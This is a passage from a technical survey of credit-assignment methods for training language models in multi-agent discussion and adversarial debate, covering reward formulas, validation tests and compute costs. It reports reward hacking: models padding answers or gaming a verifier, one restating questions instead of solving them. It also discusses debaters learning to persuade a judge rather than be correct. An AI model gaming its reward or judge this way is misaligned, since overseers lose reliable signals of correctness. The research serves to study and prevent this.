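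where $v_{k,j}$ is the verifier's score for agent $j$'s answer at turn $k$. An answer earns its own score and a share of everyone's later scores, so an agent benefits if its message helps the others. Two simpler versions use only the current score, or only the agent's own current and later scores.

These rewards add up the scores themselves instead of the changes between them, so the intermediate scores don't cancel. In the delayed-tactic example, the critic's scores average 0.55 if it objects (0.5 and 0.6) and 0.50 if it concedes (0.2 and 0.8). Averaging therefore favours the tactic that wins less often, because the intermediate score counts as much as the final one. This is less of a problem for cooperating models, which ideally give correct answers at every turn.

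Cooperation can also have delayed benefits, which Park and colleagues study with a two-turn game. An exploratory idea earns less at first than a conventional answer, but if both agents explore in the first turn, both earn 1 in the second. If, for example, exploring earns 0.4 and a conventional answer earns 0.6, an agent should explore only when its partner does so at least half of the time. An agent training with an uncooperative partner therefore correctly learns not to explore, and Park and colleagues use this result to argue for training the models together.

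The trained models improved over the course of a discussion, while untrained ones often did not. After training on the text questions, three copies of Phi-3-mini answered 67.7% of the mathematics problems correctly in the first turn and 72.0% in the third. The untrained models started at the same level and fell to 64.0%. The identical starting scores are expected because training covered only the later turns. Other evidence in the paper also suggests that the models learned to use discussion better rather than learning more mathematics. These results don't show whether the reward needed to include later scores.

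Park and colleagues also tested bonuses for changes in correctness. When they rewarded agents for adopting a correct majority answer and penalised them for abandoning one, adoptions outnumbered abandonments by 19.2% of cases, up from 17.6%. A similar bonus for disagreeing with a wrong majority had almost no effect, raising the difference from 6.6% to 6.8%. They also report a 17% improvement from rewarding wrong answers that still helped others, but by the paper's definitions that figure describes cases in which the agent's answer was right, so the table's columns seem to be swapped. The bonuses produced only modest gains in final accuracy.

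The models also found ways to exploit the verifier, although it classified more than 90% of answers correctly. They first gave very short answers with no reasoning. After Park and colleagues penalised responses of fewer than 50 tokens, the models sometimes padded their responses with meaningless text or ended them in unusual ways. Some repeated tokens or added text after the final answer. The researchers fixed each problem with a new penalty or check. A debate judge that scores every turn would face similar attempts more often than one that votes only at the end, unless its interim verdicts serve only as baselines.

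The prompts also show agents the verifier's scores for earlier answers. In an adversarial debate, showing players the interim verdicts would let them see which arguments persuade the judge and adjust in the next turn. The verdicts would then be part of the prefix and could change the debate they were supposed to measure.

#### Scoring each round separately

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which trains one model to solve mathematics problems and to reconsider its solutions. The model first writes eight solutions, each of which earns +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The trainer then selects two of them, either at random or one for each of the two most common answers. The model reads this pair and writes four or eight new responses, which earn rewards in the same way. The trainer calculates the advantages for each round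 from that round's rewards alone.

The first solutions get no credit for helping the second round. The method also doesn't explicitly reward a change from wrong to right, but this makes no difference in the second round because all the new responses start from the same pair of solutions. Any score for that pair would cancel when the trainer subtracts the group mean.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base that debated for one round averaged 61.6% on four mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 53.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Before debating, their majority answers were correct 56.7% and 54.2% of the time, respectively, so 2.5 points of the 8-point gain come from better first answers and 5.5 from better use of the debate. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy after debate rose from 33.6% to 35.8%. The method generates up to twice as many responses per problem as the baseline,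 so some of the gain may come from additional training.

The paper's theory suggests that later rounds will be harder to credit, because they change beliefs less and smaller changes take more samples to measure. In its model, agents that only count each other's answers don't change their average belief in the correct answer. That belief rises only if the agents can usefully criticise what they read, and each round adds less because the earlier evidence has accumulated. If an agent's initial belief carries as much weight as one round of evidence, the guaranteed gains in the first three rounds are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4.

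#### Rewarding changes in correctness

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* rewards changes in correctness more directly, but it trains only a small model that decides which messages each agent reads, not the debaters. A decision earns $+2a$ if the agent's answer goes from wrong to right and $-2a$ if it goes from right to wrong, where $a$ is a scale factor. If the answer stays right, cutting a message earns $a$, and in the main version so does keeping it. If the answer stays wrong, the penalty is $a/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Each decision also receives discounted rewards from the later decisions it affects.

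The scale rises from 1 in the first round to 1.5 in the second, to give later changes more weight. The unequal scale breaks the potential-based form and could have created a perverse incentive. If the rewards covered only changes, changing a right answer to a wrong one in the first round and back in the second would earn −2 + 3 = +1 before discounting, while keeping it right would earn nothing. The reward for staying right prevents this, because two rounds of correct answers earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

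The evidence for the detailed reward is weak. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, that reward gave 65.2% accuracy and a plain reward of +1 or −1 gave 64.3%. The difference is less than one problem, and results varied by about three points between runs. MasHost's earlier reward for changes in the debate's state gave 61.7%, with a similar spread. The untrained pruning model reached 63.3%.

### Measuring progress with another model

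A turn's value is normally defined on the assumption that the current players will continue the debate. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) found that for single models solving mathematics problems, it can help to measure progress with a different model, which they call a prover. The prover tries to finish the solution from before and after each step, and the step's progress is the change in the prover's success rate. A trained network predicts this progress, so the prover doesn't have to continue every new solution during training.

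The weight for a step $a$ from prefix $s$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected final result if the model in training continues, $A^\mu$ is the progress under the second model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that progress. If both models are the same, the second term is the model's own advantage. The gradient then keeps its direction and grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha$, so the progress reward adds no information.

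This formula credits each step only with its own progress. If the trainer also added the later progress, the intermediate terms would cancel as they do for interim verdicts, leaving the final result minus a baseline. The method therefore depends on a deliberate bias towards steps that help the second model. This bias is useful when the model in training fails after almost any step, because its own results then don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

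The second model's success rate must differ from step to step. A very weak model fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so neither measures progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong model's success rate instead of its progress, the trained model learned to restate the question and never solved it. Their theory also requires that the second model's ranking of the steps not conflict too much with the first model's.

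In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over training on final results alone, and the models reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model worked best for measuring progress in both cases, even though the models being trained soon became stronger than it.

In a debate, the second model could be a fixed, weaker proposer that replies to the critique. It might fail to answer the better objections even when the current proposer refutes everything, which would give the critic something to learn from. But the critic could also learn objections that work only on weak opponents, so the final verdict against the current proposer must remain part of the credit. Interim verdicts could replace the weaker proposer, since they measure progress as if the debate ended there. In the delayed-tactic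 example, adding $\alpha$ times the immediate change to the full credit gives $0.2 + 0.1\alpha$ for objecting and $0.4 - 0.2\alpha$ for conceding, so conceding still correctly ranks higher as long as $\alpha$ is below two-thirds. Setlur and colleagues tested their method without an opponent and on answers that a program could check, so it is still a guess that such a bonus would speed up debate training.

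## Checking the estimates and choosing a method

Estimating credit for a single turn is worthwhile only if different messages at that turn lead to different results. In a debate with one solution and one critique, each player speaks once, so the final verdict already gives each turn its own reward. More elaborate methods start to matter when players speak more than once, so a trainer should find out what the later turns contribute before using any of these methods.

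### Which turns affect the result

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well a weaker model can label a stronger model's solutions as correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then gave rebuttals. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, where the proposer argues alone. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening message.

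That result may not carry over to adversarial training. The critic could agree with the proposer and both could win, so the critic had less reason to bluff and the proposer had fewer bluffs to refute. The players also spoke simultaneously in each round, so neither saw the other's latest message. Elasky and colleagues had not trained the models to debate and did not study the value of rebuttals during training. Kenton and colleagues trained their players and found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak.

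Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what happens when debaters are under pressure to win, but without training them. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then imitated training with best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* messages from a pool and keeps the one that scores best for the player. In a pool of *N* messages, the one ranked *r* from the bottom survives with probability

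$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 messages and *n* = 10, the best message gets 18% of the weight and the best five get 65%. The researchers applied this selection to each player separately and checked how often the selected solutions were correct.

The experiments used 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate on the programming problems but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this exploitation of the judge on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate on the proofs.

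Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference on average. Wells and colleagues had expected this work to show that a fixed critic was better than a trained one, but the published result shows no clear difference. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, partly because strong selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimate noisy.

Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where some critiques found a numerical counterexample and others did not. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. The proposed formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique also calculated 6 and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A strong critique wrongly put the value at 4, which reduced the proposer's chance to zero. The correct value is 5,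 because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the other. The formula is wrong, so the verdict against the proposer was right, but accurately crediting critiques for winning would reward the strong one in full, including its mistake.

Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among messages that the untrained model already writes. The critic's instructions also forbade it to concede, so it could not concede first and attack later. Like the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, this one measures debate at inference, so it can't show what a rebuttal is worth once the players have learned to exploit it or defend against it.

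A team can measure how much a turn matters in its own debates. It samples several messages for that turn from the same prefix, runs several continuations of each, and averages the results for each message. The variance among these averages, minus the variance due to noise, estimates how much the choice of message matters. In the small debate, replies to an objection have a true variance of 0.04. With eight votes on each reply, judge noise adds 0.20/8 = 0.025, so a team that didn't subtract it would overstate the variance by more than half.

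This measurement can detect an effect where a test of the judge's accuracy finds none. Rebuttals can change many verdicts without changing accuracy if they save as many wrong solutions as correct ones from rejection. But if the variance is close to zero, every message at that turn has almost the same value, and no credit method will find a useful difference.

### Testing the estimates on held-out debates

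To check a credit method, a team compares its estimates with reference values from many continuations:

1. Freeze the players and the judge, and play debates on questions outside the training set.
2. Choose 200 prefixes for each turn and role, at most one per question, and sample four alternative messages from each.
3. Play 64 continuations of every message. The average result is the message's reference value, and the difference from the average of all four estimates its advantage relative to that group.
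4. Apply the credit method to the same messages with fresh votes and continuations, and repeat this several times. Subtract the group average here too, so that both sets of scores have the same baseline.
5. Record how often the signs agree, how well the method ranks the four alternatives, its mean error, and the variance between repeats.

Results should be kept separate for each turn and role, because a method that works for rebuttals but fails for solutions could look acceptable on average. The ranking should also compare only messages that continue the same prefix, so that a value function can't score well just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

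The reference values are noisy themselves, which limits the correlation that even a perfect method can reach. If the true values of the alternatives have variance *B* and the noise in each reference value has variance *e*, the limit is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+e}}$$

With 64 continuations and one vote each, *e* is at most 0.25/64 ≈ 0.004. The limit is then about 0.95 if message values typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, but only 0.62 if they differ by 5 points. In the 5-point case, raising the limit to 0.85 takes 256 continuations. Splitting the continuations in half and comparing the two sets of reference values shows how large the noise is in practice.

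One score is not enough, as the critic's turn in the small debate shows. The table's baseline is the critic's exact value, 0.4, so the true advantages are +0.2 for objecting and −0.2 for conceding.

| Credit method | Average for objecting | Average for conceding | Right sign in a single estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final verdict | +0.2 | −0.2 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Eight continuations, one vote each | +0.2 | −0.2 | 89% | 0.025 |
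| Bootstrapping with the wrong prediction of 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| Win rate over many accurately scored debates | +0.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.06 |

Estimates based on win rates always have the right sign but the wrong size. Estimates based on single verdicts sometimes have the wrong sign, but these errors average out over many repeats. The bootstrapped estimate for objecting has the wrong sign no matter how often the trainer repeats it. The trainer should therefore check sign agreement for both single estimates and averages over many repeats, since only errors that remain after averaging are bias.

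Combinations of results point to different faults:

| Result | Likely fault | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error near zero, but large variance | Too few continuations or votes | Double the continuations and see whether the variance halves |
| Predictions fit an earlier checkpoint better than the current players | Stale value function | Retrain it on recent debates only |
| Good predictions across questions, chance-level ranking within a prefix | Value function has learned only the difficulty of the question | Compare it with a network that sees only the question |
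| Correct ranking for the last turn, wrong ranking for earlier turns | Biased local reward | Check whether the order reverses after the opponent replies |
| Messages with a confident tone score too high | Value function or interim judge rewards style | Rewrite the messages plainly and score them again |
| All alternatives have nearly the same reference value | The turn matters little, or the judge rarely changes its verdict | Insert an objection that is known to be decisive |

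Zhang proposes reporting standards that fit this test. A paper should state which unit receives credit, what it is compared with, and how the debate continues after it. Scores from judges or value networks count as proxies until calibrated against continuations. Zhang also recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure replay noise, because feeding a transcript back into a model does not restore the exact state the model was in when writing it.

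For training results, the checklist requires a baseline that gives one reward to the whole run, with the same starting model and a stated compute budget. It also recommends a test that changes only the credit-assignment method, at least three random seeds or confidence intervals, and a count of the extra model calls. In Zhang's audit, only one of 15 papers on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents or multi-agent systems reported at least three seeds or confidence intervals.

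### Checking the judge against known answers

A credit method can pass every part of this test while training makes the proposer worse, because the reference values measure winning rather than correctness. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones at the start of training, and 95% of both at the end. The estimates could be exact throughout, but by the end they would reward only persuasion. More accurate credit would bring the players to that point sooner.

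The trainer needs a set of questions that have known answers and never contribute to the reward. At each checkpoint, it should record the proposer's accuracy and the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. The gap between those rates shows whether the verdict still carries information about correctness.

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the two classes. It penalises a judge that accepts everything, but it also depends on how often the judge accepts. With 74% of solutions correct, accepting everything scores 0.43 and flipping a coin scores 0.47, though neither strategy takes the solution into account. The error rates Elasky and colleagues report are easier to interpret. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of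 correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same.

They also suggest checking two conditions before using debate. The critic should classify solutions better than the judge can without help, and the judge should check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate made no difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both checks take little compute compared with a training run.

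Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. For each question, the proposer picks one of two answers and the players exchange arguments. The players see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer, and they know which judges are possible but not which one they face. The debate learning dimension, *d*, is the smallest upper limit on mistakes that cooperating players can guarantee with a deterministic strategy if no verdict is corrupted.

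For every *d* above 1, there are problems in which *k* corrupted verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*. A randomised strategy for cooperating players keeps the expected number below 16*kd*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term.

One of their examples shows how corruption can make verdicts uninformative. The correct answer is the same for every question, but on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong answer. The players don't know which pair it is, so a quarter of the verdicts mislead them. They can still learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, because most verdicts are right. Suppose instead that a third of all verdicts are corrupted and always favour the wrong answer. Only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the verdicts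 are right, so the players learn nothing from them. Over 3*k* questions, *k* corrupted verdicts lead to 1.5*k* mistakes.

These bounds allow an adversary to choose the corrupted verdicts, so they are closer to describing a judge with consistent blind spots than random voting noise, which averages out. Better credit assignment cannot fix those blind spots.

Lechner and colleagues also find that opponents who minimise their worst-case losses may fail to learn. If a critic might face an unbeatable argument every time, it can't improve its worst case, so even letting false claims stand counts as optimal. In one example, the players then make mistakes on at least a quarter of all questions on average. Leaving out the debates that the critic could not have won reduces this to at most 1.5 mistakes in total. In another example, opponents still make mistakes on half of the questions in the worst case,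 while cooperating players make at most one mistake.

If a critic has only one turn, whether it can win depends only on what came before, so leaving out unwinnable debates is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. Policy-gradient training against a fixed proposer would therefore have the same average gradient with or without those debates. The failure comes from optimising for the worst case and is not a reason to stop rewarding critics for winning.

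### What a fixed budget buys

Wells and colleagues estimated token use for their longer, four-message protocol. The models generate text six times, once for each message and once for private reasoning before each of the first two, with a limit of 768 tokens each time. One debate uses about 10,000 input tokens, 4,500 generated tokens and 8,000 tokens of gradient computation. At their prices of $0.12, $0.30 and $0.36 per million tokens, a debate costs $0.0054, more than half of it for gradient computation. They estimate that a step of 512 debates costs about $2.50 and a run of 100 steps costs $250.

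Their estimate leaves out the judge. If the judge has the same token prices, reads the four visible messages and writes up to 768 tokens of reasoning, one vote costs about $0.0006. The table shows how much of each item $250 would buy if it were all spent on that item.

| Purchase | Unit cost | Number for $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete debate with gradient and one vote | $0.0061 | 41,000 |
| Continuation after the critique, with one vote | $0.0015 | 170,000 |
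| Extra judge vote | $0.0006 | 400,000 |
| One training pass of a value network over a transcript | $0.0012 | 210,000 |

Continuations take little compute because they include only two new messages and no gradient. The compute estimate for the value network assumes that it is as large as the debaters and processes each transcript once to learn a prediction for every turn. A smaller network would need less compute.

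For the small debate, with the critic's mean reward as the baseline, estimating the critic's gradient with a standard error of 0.01 took 500 debates with one vote each, or about 120 with eight votes each. If the single reply stands for everything that follows the critique, the 500 debates cost $3.00 and the 120 cost $1.20. Sampling eight continuations after each critique, with one vote per continuation, reduces the number of debates to about 63 and the cost to $1.00.

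Extra votes therefore provide most of the saving without any branching. The continuation plan also looks slightly better here than it would in practice, because it samples fewer critiques and the example has only two possible ones. More varied critiques would remove some of its advantage. With these figures, the best number of votes per complete debate is about eight, the number Kenton and colleagues used.

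A value function used as a baseline saves no compute in training the critic in this example, because every critique has the same prefix. It can help when solutions differ. In the earlier example with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the solution accounted for 36% of the variance in the verdict. A training pass of the value network adds about 20% to the compute for each debate, so the network must predict nearly half of that variance to offset the added compute. Bootstrapping could save more, but the wrong prediction in the table of credit methods reduces the gradient from 0.1 to 0.025. That error of 0.075 is more than seven times the target standard error, and running more debates would not reduce it.

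Running the validation test on all four turns costs about $280, slightly more than the training run itself, with 200 prefixes per turn, four alternatives and 64 continuations of each. Using 50 prefixes per turn cuts this to $70 but roughly doubles the standard error of the sign agreement, from 3 to 6 percentage points. Larger models cost much more. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on roughly 52,500 debater messages, or about one cent each. At that rate, the full validation test would cost about $2,900, excluding judging.

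Wells and colleagues warn that they forgot to multiply by the number of debates per question in their first estimates. Correcting this raised the estimated cost about tenfold. Testing four configurations with three repeats each costs roughly $3,000 even with their small model.

### Matching the method to the debate

The training experiments in adversarial debate don't show which credit method is best, because none of them trained the same players with two different methods. Even for models in general, Zhang finds no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget should go to a greater number of complete runs or to more precise credit. He suspects that precise credit helps more as tasks get longer. Most debates are short, which favours starting with a simple method.

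A reasonable starting point is to use the final verdict as the reward, subtract a separate mean for each role and question, and collect about eight votes per debate if prices resemble those above. If the validation test shows that a turn matters but its credit is too noisy, the next step is to branch at one random turn. A value function should first serve as a baseline and should replace verdicts only if it can rank alternatives from the same prefix. Comparisons and interim verdicts need the same test before they are used as rewards, especially for turns that the opponent can still answer.

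In the table below, "derived" means the entry follows from the mathematics or a worked example. "Debate" means someone observed it in adversarial debate training, and "other tasks" means it comes from cooperative or single-agent experiments or from other games.

| Condition | Final verdict for every turn | Branching | Value function | Comparisons or interim verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn per player | Usually sufficient (derived) | Removes differences between solutions from the critic's credit (derived) | Can do the same as a baseline (derived) | Safest for the last speaker, whom nobody answers (derived) |
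| Several turns per player | Unbiased, but each turn is harder to measure (derived) | Produced more persuasive debaters, with no test against other methods (debate) | One prediction per turn beat one per token (other tasks) | Must account for later replies (derived) |
| Noisy judge | Add votes until other noise dominates (derived) | Spread votes over several continuations (derived) | Averages over past verdicts but learns the judge's consistent errors (derived) | Uniformly random labelling errors badly hurt learning in one task (other tasks) |
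| Expensive continuations | Needs none (derived) | Branch at one random turn (debate) | Needs none, but ranked reasoning steps poorly (other tasks) | Can avoid them, at the risk of bias (derived) |
| Delayed tactics | Correct on average (derived); conceding before attacking emerged, for unclear reasons (debate) | Correct if every branch reaches a verdict (derived) | Bootstrapping works only if the network foresees the payoff (derived) | Immediate rewards can reverse the ranking (derived) |
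| Fast-changing opponent | Uses current results (derived) | Uses current results if the trainer samples new branches (derived) | Use as a baseline, since stale predictions can reverse the update (derived); more training passes helped (other tasks) | Can miss the opponent's new replies (derived) |
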